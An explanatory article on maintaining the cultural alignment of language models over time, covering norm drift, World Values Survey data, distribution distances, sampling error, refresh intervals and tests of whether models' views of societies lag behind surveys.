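# Keeping the cultural alignment of language models up to date

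## What cultural alignment is, and why some propose to maintain it continuously

A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text to answer questions and hold conversations. Its cultural alignment is how well its answers or behaviour fit the norms, values and knowledge of a particular group, such as a country, a religious community or the speakers of a dialect. To improve that fit, developers use material collected at a particular time, such as survey results, examples that local people have judged, and test questions with an answer key. But what the group does, values or finds acceptable keeps changing. This change, called norm drift, can make a once-correct answer wrong. Some researchers therefore propose continuous localisation, which treats cultural adaptation as recurring maintenance rather than a one-time correction.

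Researchers disagree about what cultural alignment consists of. Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, cite one definition that requires a system to mirror its users' collective beliefs, values and norms, and another that also includes knowledge, art, law and custom. The test questions they list range from where in Singapore the Merlion statue stands to whether men make better business executives than women. The statue's location is unlikely to change, but opinion about women in management may well change, so some parts of a test that mixes the two kinds of question will go out of date sooner than others.

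Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, define an aligned model as one that reproduces the spread of a population's views. For example, some Danes oppose abortion, though the issue is far less contentious in Denmark than in the United States. A model that always gave the typical Danish answer would misdescribe Denmark because it would leave out the Danes who oppose abortion.

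### Adapting a model and scoring the result

Cultural prompting adapts a language model's responses to a culture by changing the request without changing the model. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, for example, Jia, Lam and Wang (2026) gave ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 a message, in Chinese or English, in which a friend sounds mildly depressed, and told them to respond as people living in China or the United States would.

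A developer who wants more can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on local data. People in Chengdu write replies to the friend, or choose the better of two, and the training adjusts the model's weights to make its replies more like the ones they wrote or chose. With retrieval, a search program finds relevant passages in a collection of local texts, perhaps a counselling service's advice to friends, and adds them to the student's question before the model answers.

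These methods go out of date in different ways. A prompt that names China relies on what the model learned about China from its training text, so that information is at least as old as the text. Fine-tuning preserves the raters' judgements from when they gave them. Anyone can replace a document in a retrieval collection overnight, but someone first has to notice that it is out of date.

To find out whether the adaptation worked, researchers use a benchmark, a set of test items with recorded answers. One item might describe the friend's message, offer two replies and ask which one people in Chengdu would find more fitting. The reply that local annotators chose most often is the key, and the model's score is the share of items on which it picks the key. This method is simple but loses information. If 55 of 100 annotators would suggest a walk and 45 would ask outright about the depression, the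 key records only the walk.

Surveys allow a finer comparison. A survey distribution is the share of a population choosing each answer to a question in a given year, and researchers can ask a model for shares of its own. Where the answers lie on a scale of $K$ ordered options, the distribution distance between two sets of shares $P$ and $Q$ is the normalised Wasserstein distance

$$D(P,Q)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\left|F_P(k)-F_Q(k)\right|$$

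where $F_P(k)$ is the share in $P$ choosing option $k$ or a lower one. It gives the average distance that respondents would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other, as a fraction of the scale's length. Identical distributions have distance 0; two populations massed at opposite ends have distance 1. Say that the shares on a four-point question go from 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent to 50, 30, 15 and 5. The cumulative shares differ by 10, 10 and 5 points, so the distance is 0.25 divided by 3, or about 0.08. The same arithmetic serves for norm drift (one population in two years) and for misfit (a model against a population).

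### The World Values Survey and the Inglehart–Welzel map

Most such comparisons need a survey that has asked the same questions in many countries over a long period, and researchers usually use the World Values Survey. According to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey (WVS)*, a project page at the University of Michigan, the survey has run in successive waves since 1981, in over 120 countries with almost 90 percent of the world's population. According to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*, the seventh wave covered 2017 to 2022, with a final update in April 2024. Combined with the European Values Study, it has answers from more than 156,000 people in 92 countries or regions. An eighth wave began in January 2024, with fieldwork planned until 2026. A developer who relies on the seventh wave in 2026 is using answers that are mostly four to nine years old.

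The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed the survey into a map with two axes. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and reflects how much importance people give to religion, obedience to authority and traditional family norms. The horizontal axis runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (tolerance, gender equality, participation and quality of life).

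A country's place on the map depends on ten indicators, described in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026). Eight are questions with a single scale, such as how proud respondents are of their nationality (1 to 4) or how far they think some act is justifiable (1 to 10). For the ninth, respondents choose up to five qualities that children should learn at home, and the map uses four of them: independence, determination, religious faith and obedience. For the tenth, they choose the two most important national goals from a list of four. Daryani and colleagues standardise each component against all respondents, orient it so that higher scores mean more secular or more self-expressive values, and average the components of each axis.

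Other researchers reach the map by principal component analysis, a technique that finds the few directions along which data vary most. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) gives the conversion from the first two components to map coordinates:

$$x = 1.81\cdot PC_1 + 0.38, \qquad y = 1.61\cdot PC_2 - 0.01$$

Researchers place a model on the map in the same way, by asking it the ten questions and running its answers through the same arithmetic. They then measure the straight-line distance from its point to a country's. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) did this for five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, on a map of 107 countries and territories. When the prompt named no country, all five were closest to the English-speaking and Protestant European countries and farthest from the African-Islamic ones. *Prompt Programming for Cultural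 Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar Western lean in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Naming a country in the prompt often moved the models towards that country's survey position, but only part of the way, and for some countries it failed.

Rystrøm and colleagues used the survey but not the map. They asked models to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic, in English, Danish, Dutch or Portuguese, and correlated the share in favour with the real share. Better command of a language went with better cultural alignment in Google's Gemma models but not in OpenAI's. The models' answers were also less consistent than those of human populations. When the researchers resampled human respondents, a country's answers correlated with themselves at 0.66 to 0.84, and the correlations for the models were lower. Anyone comparing two versions of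 a model therefore has to rule out this noise before concluding that there has been a cultural shift.

The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) reports that countries' positions relative to one another have been "astoundingly stable" since the early 1980s, even though countries have generally moved towards more secular and self-expressive values. If countries move together, a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell Sweden from Egypt may stay valid for decades, while one that tests what Egyptians now think becomes outdated. Daryani and colleagues make a related distinction between snapshot alignment, which is how closely a model matches a society's most recently surveyed position, and change alignment, which is how well it reproduces the direction, size and timing of the society's change.

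### Where "continuous localisation" comes from

The expression comes from software, where localisation means adapting a product to a target market, mainly by translating the on-screen text. For a long time, developers left this until the end. Kabát (2023), in *Possible Translation Problems, Their Causes, and Solutions in Agile Localization of Software*, describes two older routines: translators either start work after the release or catch up during a "string freeze", when developers lock the text for a period that can last several weeks. Both routines cause trouble once a company ships updates every week, so a newer one runs translation alongside development. Weblate, a translation platform, describes this process in its documentation, *Continuous localization*. When developers change the text, the platform fetches the changed files, translators work on them as they arrive, and the platform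 sends the results back into the product. Master CAWEB's *Continuous Localization*, from a translation programme at the University of Strasbourg, adds that this requires a permanent team of translators and reviewers whose schedule matches the development cycle.

Kabát observes that scholars have largely neglected the practice and that much of the writing on it comes from agencies that sell it. The article's evidence is a close reading of one product with 15,254 strings (the separate pieces of text that translators receive), and it concentrates on what goes wrong. A translator who gets only the new strings loses the context. For example, "search box", alone and in lower case, may be part of a split sentence or a phrase that the program will insert into other sentences, and in a language with grammatical cases the two need different translations. An annotator who rejudges a single old benchmark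 item without its scenario and instructions has much the same problem.

Maintaining a cultural resource differs from translating software in how the work starts. In software, a developer's edit starts the work, and the platform shows translators exactly which strings are new. If people in Chengdu begin to find a certain reply to a depressed friend cold, no repository records the change. Maintainers of a cultural resource have to look for such changes themselves, even when there are none to find.

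### The proposal of March 2026

*Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026) extends the idea to cultural alignment. It recommends treating alignment as "ongoing localization rather than one-time correction" because adaptation depends on the task and the community, and both change. It also recommends alternatives to publishing benchmarks as "one-off releases that implicitly fix culture at collection time".

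The first is a refresh cycle, a schedule or trigger for checking items and then re-annotating, replacing or retiring them. Re-annotation means asking people to judge existing items again, to see whether the recorded answers still hold. The other request is for versioned slices. A slice is a labelled part of a benchmark that researchers score separately, such as the items for one community, topic and collection period. A version is a dated release whose items and answer keys stay fixed. In the Chengdu case, the friend's message would sit in a slice for that city, mental health and the year of collection. Annotators would judge it again when the cycle came round, and if the key changed, the new key would go into a new version while the old version stayed available for comparison.

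Bagheri Nezhad gives two reasons why cultural benchmarks need continuous maintenance more than other benchmarks do. What matters locally can shift faster than general competence in a language, and some communities become visible only after people have begun to use a system. A further argument, about power, is that upkeep helps stop majority defaults from becoming the standard. A majority default is a dominant group's answer that a model gives when nothing else is specified, or that a benchmark marks as the only right one.

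The paper synthesizes more than 50 others and contains no experiment of its own. Bagheri Nezhad says it is neither a formal meta-analysis nor an exhaustive survey, and proposes no cycle length, trigger or budget for maintenance. Its table of recommended evaluation practices has five layers, none of which is maintenance. Where the paper calls maintenance necessary, it cites an audit of 105 benchmarks, two papers on building cultural datasets (one of them SAFARI, made with the communities concerned) and a critique from anthropology, *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025).

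### The case from anthropology

That critique starts from what anthropologists mean by culture. Early in the twentieth century, Franz Boas argued against describing peoples by lists of traits. Clifford Geertz later described culture as webs of significance that people spin and an observer has to interpret, and Erving Goffman studied how people perform and negotiate meanings in everyday encounters. On these accounts, culture is something people enact and argue over as they do so, rather than something they simply have.

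AlKhamissi and colleagues read 20 benchmarks and sorted them by how each defines culture. Some treat it as knowledge, such as facts about foods and holidays. Others treat it as preference, a set of shared attitudes that a survey can measure. A third framing is dynamics, or how people make meaning in a particular situation, and a fourth is bias, where the items test for stereotypes. Most of the prominent benchmarks rely on knowledge or preference, the two framings that treat culture as fixed. They also describe six recurring faults and show in a table which benchmarks have them.

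| Fault | What happens | Benchmarks marked, of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Platform bias | Users of Reddit, X or Wikipedia stand in for everyone | 20 |
| Country as culture | A national border serves as a cultural one | 6 |
| Annotators as representatives | A few people's labels count as the group's norms | 16 |
| Moral simplification | Judgements shrink to a rating scale or a yes or no | 7 |
| Assumed consensus | The majority's vote becomes the right answer | 6 |
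| Missing context | Items lack the history and setting that give a norm its sense | 4 |

The counts deserve little weight. The paper covers benchmarks chosen by hand so that each could be read in depth, and its table lists 21 while its text gives 20. The two also disagree in places about faults. For example, the text lists missing context as a fault of BBQ and CASA, but the table doesn't mark it for either. The paper covers only text-based resources and leaves out several datasets that it describes as real progress, including PRISM. It also doesn't study models in use. It shows that these faults exist in well-known benchmarks, but not how common they are in the field.

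The critique supports refresh cycles only indirectly, because none of the six faults it identifies is the age of the data. It does treat culture as changing, and it recommends repeated annotation so that researchers can follow how views evolve, but it did not check whether any recorded answer was out of date.

Orlowski and colleagues argue that alignment exists only in particular interactions and is never a general property of a model. They borrow Geertz's example of the wink and the twitch, which are the same movement of an eyelid but have quite different meanings. A score of 90 percent on cultural questions need not reflect any cultural depth. If they are right, updating a thin record every year makes it current but no deeper. This objection counts against broad claims of cultural competence. It has less force against the narrower aim that a benchmark of what people in Chengdu find fitting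 should match what they find fitting now.

### Three faults and four claims

Discussions of outdated benchmarks easily confuse three problems. First, a group may be missing. For example, nobody asked speakers of Yi, a minority language of Sichuan, about the depressed friend, and the remedy is to ask them. Second, a group's norms may be out of date because its annotators answered some years ago and would answer differently today. Re-annotation can detect this, provided the new annotators resemble the old ones. Otherwise, differences between the annotators can look like a change in the group's norms. Third, the benchmark may record only the majority answer within a group. In the question about the friend, 45 in 100 respondents chose to ask about the depression, but the answer key left out their choice. New data will not fix this if the maintainers still take a majority vote. They need an answer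 key that keeps the spread of answers, or separate scores for the subgroups.

The last two failures interact. Suppose support for suggesting a walk falls from 70 percent to 55 and then to 45. At 55 percent, the answer key stays the same, so re-annotation seems to show no change. At 45 percent, the key changes, and a model that gives the same answer as the year before is now marked wrong. A benchmark that stores only one correct answer per question therefore hides gradual drift and then exaggerates it. To track changing norms, a maintainer has to store the distribution of responses.

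The proposal combines four claims, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that norms change enough to matter. Some change is beyond doubt, since the World Values Survey has recorded it for four decades. To matter, the change must exceed sampling error and be large enough, within the working life of a model or benchmark, to alter a model's score or the advice it gives a user.

Models might keep up with cultural change without maintenance, since developers train new ones on newer text. The claim that models lag therefore needs separate evidence. Daryani and colleagues support it with their finding that models' pictures of countries tend to trail the latest survey position by several years.

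The claim that maintenance repairs the lag is a causal one. Retraining a model, rewriting its prompt or replacing the texts it retrieves changes the model, while refreshing a benchmark corrects only the measurement. To show that an update repaired the lag, a researcher needs to compare the updated model with the same model without the update, and check that the update did not make something else worse.

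The claim that neglect entrenches majority defaults is the hardest to test, because it concerns effects over several rounds of building and using models. If it is true, minority answers should become rarer when resources are neglected but not when they are maintained. But maintenance might also entrench the majority, if each update uses the annotators who are easiest to reach and keeps their majority answer. Bagheri Nezhad's paper does not compare the effects of neglect and maintenance.

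## Measure how fast norms change and set a refresh interval

How often a maintainer should recheck a benchmark depends on how much opinion changes in a year. To estimate that rate, the maintainer needs at least two surveys that asked the same population the same question. The distribution distance measures the gap between the two sets of answers as a single number by comparing their cumulative shares.

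### Two surveys, one distance

*ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) reports how people in Bangladesh answered a survey question in 1996 and 2018 on whether army rule was a good or bad way to govern the country.

| Answer | 1996 (%) | 2018 (%) | Cumulative, 1996 | Cumulative, 2018 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 1.0 | 13.1 | 1.0 | 13.1 | 12.1 |
| Fairly good | 5.8 | 25.9 | 6.8 | 39.0 | 32.2 |
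| Fairly bad | 23.1 | 22.2 | 29.9 | 61.2 | 31.3 |
| Very bad | 70.1 | 38.9 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The differences add up to 75.6 points. Dividing by three (one less than the number of options) gives about 25 points, or a distance of 0.25, which means the average respondent would have to move a quarter of the way along the scale. Yet "very bad" is the most common answer in both years, so a benchmark that stores only the most common answer would have the same answer key in 2018 as in 1996.

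The opposite happened in the United States between 1987 and 1992, on a question about how much conflict there is between the unemployed and people with jobs. "Not very strong" led "strong" by 43.3 percent to 39.2 in 1987, and "strong" led by 40.4 to 38.8 in 1992. The cumulative shares differ by only 2.8, 4.0 and 0.5 points, so the distance is 0.024. The key changes from "not very strong" to "strong" even though the overall answers barely changed.

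The distance does not show which way answers moved, so a maintainer needs to record the direction separately, such as by noting the change in the average answer. In Bangladesh all three cumulative shares moved towards approval of army rule. When all the shares move in the same direction, the distance equals the size of the change in the average answer divided by the length of the scale. When some shares move one way and some the other, the distance is larger than that.

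Saha and colleagues made this calculation for 10,360 pairs, each consisting of the oldest and newest available answers to one question in one country. The pairs cover 72 countries between 1985 and 2022. They used 408 questions with a consistent, ordered answer scale from the World Values Survey and the International Social Survey Programme, which covers one topic a year and returns to each topic roughly every decade. They required at least 500 respondents per country and round, and weighted the answers so that over-represented groups counted for less.

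| Category | Distance | Pairs | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | up to 0.03 | 2,607 | 25% |
| Moderate shift | 0.03 to 0.10 | 5,535 | 53% |
| Strong shift | 0.10 to 0.20 | 1,828 | 18% |
| Very strong shift | 0.20 or more | 390 | 4% |

The most common answer stayed the same in 68.2 percent of the pairs that shifted, as in Bangladesh, and changed in 8.5 percent of the stable pairs, as in the United States. An answer key that records only the most common answer therefore misses about two-thirds of the shifts. This problem is separate from how well models do on the benchmark, where the six that Saha and colleagues tested captured only part of the larger shifts.

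These counts show how far opinion moved but not how fast, because the two surveys in a pair may be five years apart, as in the American example, or more than thirty. For surveys twenty years apart, a moderate shift is between 0.0015 and 0.005 a year, and a very strong one is at least 0.01 a year. Bangladesh's shift of 0.25 over 22 years is about 0.011 a year, which is fast. Opinion in France also moved fast on whether people worry too much about the environment and not enough about prices and jobs. The share agreeing fell from 46.5 percent in 2010 to 17.4 percent in 2020, so the distance is at least 0.10 over the decade, or 0.01 a year.

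### Which way norms have moved

*Global Increases in Individualism* (Santos, Varnum and Grossmann, 2017) examined 51 years of data on practices and values in 78 countries and found that individualism rose in most of them, though there were many exceptions. These values include wanting one's children to be independent and ranking friends higher relative to family. The Association for Psychological Science puts the worldwide rise at roughly 12 percent since 1960, which is slow, and its press release *Individualistic Practices and Values Increasing Around the World* describes China as an exception that deserves closer study. Differences between countries remained large.

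Differences in values between countries have grown on many questions. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, used World Values Survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They put answers to 40 questions on a common scale from 0 to 1 and measured how widely the country averages were spread in each survey wave. The spread grew on 27 of the 40 questions. It grew most on tolerance and personal freedom, by 141 percent for whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 61 percent for euthanasia. Europe, Oceania and the Americas moved towards acceptance, while the averages for Asia and Africa stayed about the same. Most of the widening came in the first five waves, and the spread has since levelled off.

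This can be consistent with the World Values Survey's report that countries' relative positions have been remarkably stable. If countries spread out from roughly the same starting order, their ranking holds while the gaps between them widen. On a single question, though, the order can change. When the survey first reached Australia, 39 percent of respondents named obedience as an important quality in a child, against 32 percent in Pakistan's first survey. In the latest surveys, the figures were 18 percent in Australia and 49 percent in Pakistan. On a yes-or-no item, the distance is the change in the share, so Australia moved by 0.21 and Pakistan by 0.17 in the opposite direction. A single drift rate for the whole world, or for all questions in a country, would be wrong for both countries.

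Most of this evidence concerns contested moral and political matters. A benchmark about how to reply to a depressed friend is closer to everyday manners, which researchers have tracked far less. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, 2025) asked 25,422 people in 90 societies how appropriate various behaviours were in ten settings, such as a funeral, a bus or a job interview. They could compare the ratings for 12 of the behaviours with those Gelfand and colleagues had collected about twenty years earlier, and they report the change for 22 societies.

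Ratings of crying rose in all 22, by an average of 0.56 on a six-point scale. Ratings of listening to music on headphones rose by 0.48 and eating by 0.28, while flirting fell by 0.34 and arguing by 0.31. So norms became more permissive overall but stricter about some conduct. Since the scale has five steps, the change for crying implies a distance of at least 0.11 in about 22 years, or 0.005 a year. That is half the rate for the Bangladeshi question and near the top of the moderate range. The samples are weak for this purpose. Most respondents answered online, their average age was 27, more than half were students, and some of the older national samples had just over a hundred people. But the pattern of change was very similar across societies, which is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

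What people say can also change at a different speed from what they feel. *Study finds global downturn in bias against stigmatized groups* (Yates, 2025) describes results from 1.4 million visitors in 33 countries to Project Implicit, a website that tests attitudes. Between 2009 and 2019, self-reported bias fell on all five topics, by amounts ranging from 18 percent for body weight to 43 percent for sexuality. The site also measures implicit bias, which researchers infer from how quickly people sort words and images into pairs. Implicit bias about sexuality fell by 36 percent, but for age, race and body weight it stayed level, and for skin tone it dropped and then climbed, ending about 20 percent higher. A benchmark of what people find acceptable to say should follow the self-reports, but they should not be treated as a measure of private feeling.

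National figures again differ from the average. According to the table in Kurdi, Charlesworth and Mair's *Online Supplement for International stability and change in explicit and implicit attitudes*, self-reported bias about sexuality fell from 0.96 to 0.23 standard deviations in Brazil but only from 0.84 to 0.74 in Russia, and it rose from 0.21 to 0.69 in South Korea. The early samples were small, so any single country's starting value may be unreliable.

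### Telling drift from noise

Two surveys of an unchanged population will still disagree a little, because each reaches different people. If half of 1,000 randomly chosen respondents agree with a statement, the 95 percent margin of error on that share is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{1000}}\approx 0.031$$

or about 3 points either way. The difference between two such surveys has a wider margin, about 4.4 points, because both carry error. A move from 50 percent to 54 could be nothing at all.

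Planning a survey takes a slightly different sum. Suppose the maintainer accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and wants an 80 percent chance (the survey's power) of detecting a real change of size $\delta$ in a share near $p$. The number of people needed in each round is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

For a 5-point change around 50 percent, that gives about 1,570 people per round. Halving the change quadruples the number, so a 2.5-point change requires about 6,300.

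Existing surveys fall somewhat short of this. According to *Tracking the Pulse of the People* (Alexander, 2022), a grant record with a later final report, the World Values Survey's latest round in South Africa had 4,000 respondents, roughly three times as many as the survey's other national samples, and a margin of error below 2 percent. A typical national sample is therefore about 1,300 people, enough to detect a 5-point change about seven times in ten.

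Annotation panels are far smaller. Two panels of 100 people have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change only if it reaches about 20 points. In the Chengdu example, support for suggesting a walk fell from 55 percent to 45, which flipped the key, but panels of that size would show a statistically significant difference less than a third of the time. Whether the key flips is therefore weak evidence of whether the norm has changed.

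Sampling error can make an unchanged population look as if it had moved, because the distribution distance cannot be negative and so the errors do not average out around zero. Saha and colleagues measured this effect by repeatedly drawing two samples of 500 from the same set of answers. The median distance between the samples was 0.016, and for a typical question one draw in twenty exceeded 0.034. Their cut-off for a stable pair, 0.03, is therefore near the upper end of the range that sampling noise usually produces. All the strong and very strong shifts, and 90.1 percent of the moderate ones, were larger than sampling alone would plausibly produce.

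Sampling error distorts an estimated speed most when the surveys are close together. Two samples of 500 taken two years apart from an unchanged population would typically show an apparent drift of 0.008 a year, nearly as fast as Bangladesh's. Longer gaps, larger samples or a trend line through three or more rounds all reduce the problem.

The calculations above also assume simple random samples. National surveys usually interview people in clusters and weight the answers afterwards, and both tend to widen the true margin of error. Testing many questions also produces false alarms. A maintainer who tests 400 unchanged questions at the 5 percent level should expect about 20, so anyone planning to rewrite the answer keys should first recheck the items flagged as changed.

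### Changes in the question, the method or the sample

A larger sample does not remove differences caused by the survey itself, most obviously by changes in wording. Saha and colleagues kept only questions whose answer scale had stayed consistent. The European Values Study's *Survey 2026* describes a revised questionnaire that adds topics from European Union policy but keeps the long-running questions. When a question has to change, researchers usually ask half the sample the old version and half the new one in the same round. The difference between the halves is the effect of the wording, which the maintainer can subtract from the trend.

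Even when an item's wording stays the same, the behaviour it describes may change. Someone listening to headphones on a bus in 2001 probably had a portable disc player, but in 2023 they might have been on a call. Some of the rise that Eriksson and colleagues found may therefore reflect a change in the activity itself. A benchmark's recorded answer is out of date in either case, but the explanation affects which related items also need checking.

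Survey mode, meaning whether people answer face to face, by telephone or on a screen, matters most for sensitive topics, because people are often more guarded with an interviewer in the room. If a country's survey switches from home visits to web forms between rounds, attitudes to abortion may therefore appear to change even if they haven't. Here too, the remedy is to run both modes side by side once and measure the gap.

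Changes in who answers the survey are harder to handle. Suppose 70 percent of people under 40 accept some behaviour and 40 percent of older people do. A sample split evenly by age gives 55 percent. If the next sample is 70 percent young, the result is 61 percent, although nobody has changed their mind. If the survey happened to reach more young people, the maintainer should weight the ages back to their true shares. But if the country has become younger, 61 percent is correct, and weighting to the old age structure would erase a real change in the population's norms.

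Growth in sample size can also create a false trend. On Project Implicit's sexuality test, the average number of respondents per country rose from 535 in 2009 to 1,404 in 2019. Averages from small samples vary more, so countries may have looked more different in 2009 than they really were. In simulations by Kurdi and colleagues, countries appeared to converge in 33.5 percent of runs with the actual sample sizes, compared with 6 percent when every country had 1,000 respondents each year. The researchers warn that the convergence they had reported may be spurious. Jackson and Medvedev's finding of divergence therefore looks stronger by comparison. They repeated part of their analysis on 33 countries that took part in the 1990s, the 2000s and the 2010s, and found that national values were further apart in the two later decades than in the first.

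### The refresh interval

With a drift rate in hand, the interval is a division:

$$T=\frac{\tau}{r}$$

Here $\tau$ is the error the maintainer will tolerate, measured as a distance between distributions, and $r$ is the drift per year. A tolerance of 0.05 and a drift of 0.01 a year give an interval of five years. At 0.005 a year, the rate for crying in public, the interval is ten years, and at 0.0025 it is twenty. On this basis, most survey questions about values can be rechecked after a decade or more, but a small group that changes faster should be rechecked every few years, so it makes little sense to recheck everything on the same date.

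The tolerance should depend on how the benchmark stores the answer. If it stores a single key for an item with two options, the tolerance is the majority's lead over 50 percent. The majority on the Chengdu walk item was 55 percent, so a shift of 5 percentage points is enough to change the key. An item with 90 percent agreement can shift by 40 points. At 1 point a year, the first key lasts five years and the second lasts forty. If the benchmark stores the whole distribution, there is no threshold at which the answer flips, so the maintainer has to decide how wrong a percentage may be before it misleads someone.

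The simple formula is generous, because it treats the recorded answers as exact and brand new. Neither is usually true. If $e$ is the sampling error already in the record and $a$ is the age of the answers when the benchmark comes out, a more careful version is

$$T=\frac{\tau-e}{r}-a$$

If $e$ is 0.016, the median noise for samples of 500, and the answers are already a year old at release, the five-year interval shrinks to about two and a half years. This is close to a worst case, since sampling error and drift sometimes cancel, but it shows why a benchmark may need checking soon after release.

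Survey size also limits how often checking is useful. If the share of people answering yes to a question moves by 0.01, or one percentage point, a year, confirming one year's change would take about 39,000 people in each round. A survey of 1,570 people could detect the change only after five years, when it would also reach a tolerance of 0.05. With 1,000 people, detection would take more than six years, so the answers would be out of tolerance before the survey could reliably show it. Running a small panel every year would mostly record noise, but its maintainer can pool several items on the same topic, accept a wider tolerance or pay for more respondents.

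New items have no history from which to estimate a drift rate. The best available guess is the rate for similar questions in the same country, and the first refresh interval should be short in case that guess is poor.

### Reversals and sudden events

Dividing by a yearly rate makes sense only if opinion keeps moving in the same direction at about the same speed. Daryani and colleagues classify national paths for 40 countries into several shapes, and a straight line is only one of them. Suppose opinion moves by 0.08 in five years and then returns to where it started in the next five. Comparing the first and last surveys gives a distance of zero and an infinite refresh interval, even though the recorded answers were out of tolerance for several years in the middle.

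One well-documented reversal occurred in the United States. In *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes* (2022), Charlesworth and Banaji reported that self-reported bias among American visitors to Project Implicit fell on every topic between 2007 and 2020, by between 22 percent for age and 98 percent for race. Their forecasts for 2017 to 2020, based on earlier data, were also largely accurate. At that point a maintainer would have had good grounds to expect the decline to continue.

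The trend then reversed. Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji (2026), in *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V*, analysed data from 2.5 million American respondents from 2021 to 2024 and found that bias increased on all seven topics. The rises were steepest for sexuality, transgender identity, race and skin tone, between 10 and 108 percent on self-reports and between 6 and 13 percent on implicit measures. The largest percentages can mislead, because even a small increase is a large percentage when bias starts close to zero, as it did for race in 2020. The researchers weighted the data to keep the mix of respondents constant, so a change in who responded is unlikely to explain the rise. They suggest, more tentatively, that political events and rhetoric drove the reversal. Younger people, whose bias had fallen the most, now showed larger increases than older people, so a maintainer who had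 used young people's attitudes to predict future norms would have been wrong about the young as well.

If a court ruling or a scandal shifts opinion by 0.08 within a few months, a five-year schedule leaves the old answer in place for years. A schedule therefore needs triggers, conditions that bring a check forward. A trigger could be a new law on an item's subject or a run of complaints from users in the community concerned. A short yearly survey on a few fast-moving questions could also trigger a check whenever its results differ from the recorded answers by more than noise would produce. Charlesworth and colleagues found in an exploratory analysis that implicit attitudes turned before self-reports did. Tracking implicit attitudes may therefore give earlier warning, but one exploratory result is too little evidence to build a maintenance system on.

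A trigger should start a check, and maintainers should not change the answer key until the check is done. Around 2016, Americans' bias on race, skin tone, disability and body weight rose for about a year and then began falling again. A maintainer who had rewritten the keys when bias first rose would have had to change them back. Waiting for a second measurement delays an update by some months, so if an item affects advice on someone's safety, it may be better to withdraw it in the meantime.

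Triggers can't replace the schedule, because slow drift rarely comes with a noticeable event. For example, crying in public became more acceptable over two decades, but no single year stands out.

### How often new survey data arrive

A refresh interval is of little use if no new survey answers are available when it ends. The large surveys repeat a question every five to ten years, so they can keep a model within a tolerance of 0.05 only if the norm drifts by no more than that between surveys.

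| Survey | Time between rounds | Fastest drift that stays within 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey, as planned | 5 years | 0.010 a year |
| World Values Survey, last two starts (2017 and 2024) | 7 years | 0.007 a year |
| European Values Study | about 9 years | 0.006 a year |
| International Social Survey Programme, one topic | about 10 years | 0.005 a year |

FORS's *EVS in a nutshell* dates the European rounds to 1981, 1990, 1999, 2008 and 2017, which gives the nine-year interval. All four schedules are frequent enough for questions whose answers change slowly, but not for the Bangladeshi question on army rule.

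Delays in fieldwork and publication add to the gap. The European Values Study began its 2017 round in September 2017 but, because of the pandemic, didn't finish until October 2021, and the final data came out in May 2022. The World Values Survey's seventh wave started in 2017 and includes interviews held in India in 2023. Answers in the same wave can therefore be up to six years apart, so a maintainer should record the year of each country's interviews rather than the wave.

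The end date of the eighth wave is uncertain. The World Values Survey gives 2026 on its website, but Alexander expects completion by the end of 2028. Interviewers finished in South Africa in December 2024. The Policy Institute at King's announced a £1 million grant to run the survey in the United Kingdom in 2026 (*Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*). No data from the wave were available when Saha and colleagues published their benchmark in 2026, so their newest answers date from 2022.

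If the later date is right, a country that last took part in 2017 could wait eleven years for new figures. At a change of 0.01 a year, the old figures would by then be off by 0.11, which *ChronoCulture* calls a strong shift. For questions whose answers change this fast, maintainers will have to collect answers themselves between waves and occasionally use the long-running surveys to check that their own samples are still reliable.

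## Test whether a model's picture of a society is out of date

Dated survey answers can also show whether a model's picture of a society is out of date. A tester asks the model to predict how a population would answer a survey question, then checks which year's real answers the prediction most resembles. Daryani and colleagues published a large-scale test of this kind in September 2026, and Saha and colleagues published another in October, in the half of ChronoCulture that deals with models.

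### Three prompts and a set of dated answers

The prompt asks the model what share of people would give each answer, such as 5 percent "very good" and 20 percent "fairly good". Earlier research, which both teams cite, found this more accurate than asking the model the question repeatedly and counting its replies. A model's replies vary for reasons that have little to do with how people in a country differ.

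Daryani and colleagues put each question in three ways.

| The prompt names | Opening words | Use |
|---|---|---|
| No country or year | "Consider a population of adults" | Baseline, to see what naming a country adds |
| A country | "Consider adults living in Argentina" | Snapshot alignment and default period |
| A country and a year | "Consider adults living in Argentina in 2017" | Change alignment |

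Testers have to keep the rest of the prompt the same. When Saha and colleagues repeated prompts to Llama-3.3-70B, the average distance between its answer distributions was only 0.003. When they reworded the instruction, for instance by asking about 100 adults, the answers moved by 0.06 to 0.07, as much as opinion on many questions moves in decades. A tester who rewords the prompt between two rounds could easily mistake the effect of the new wording for a change in the model.

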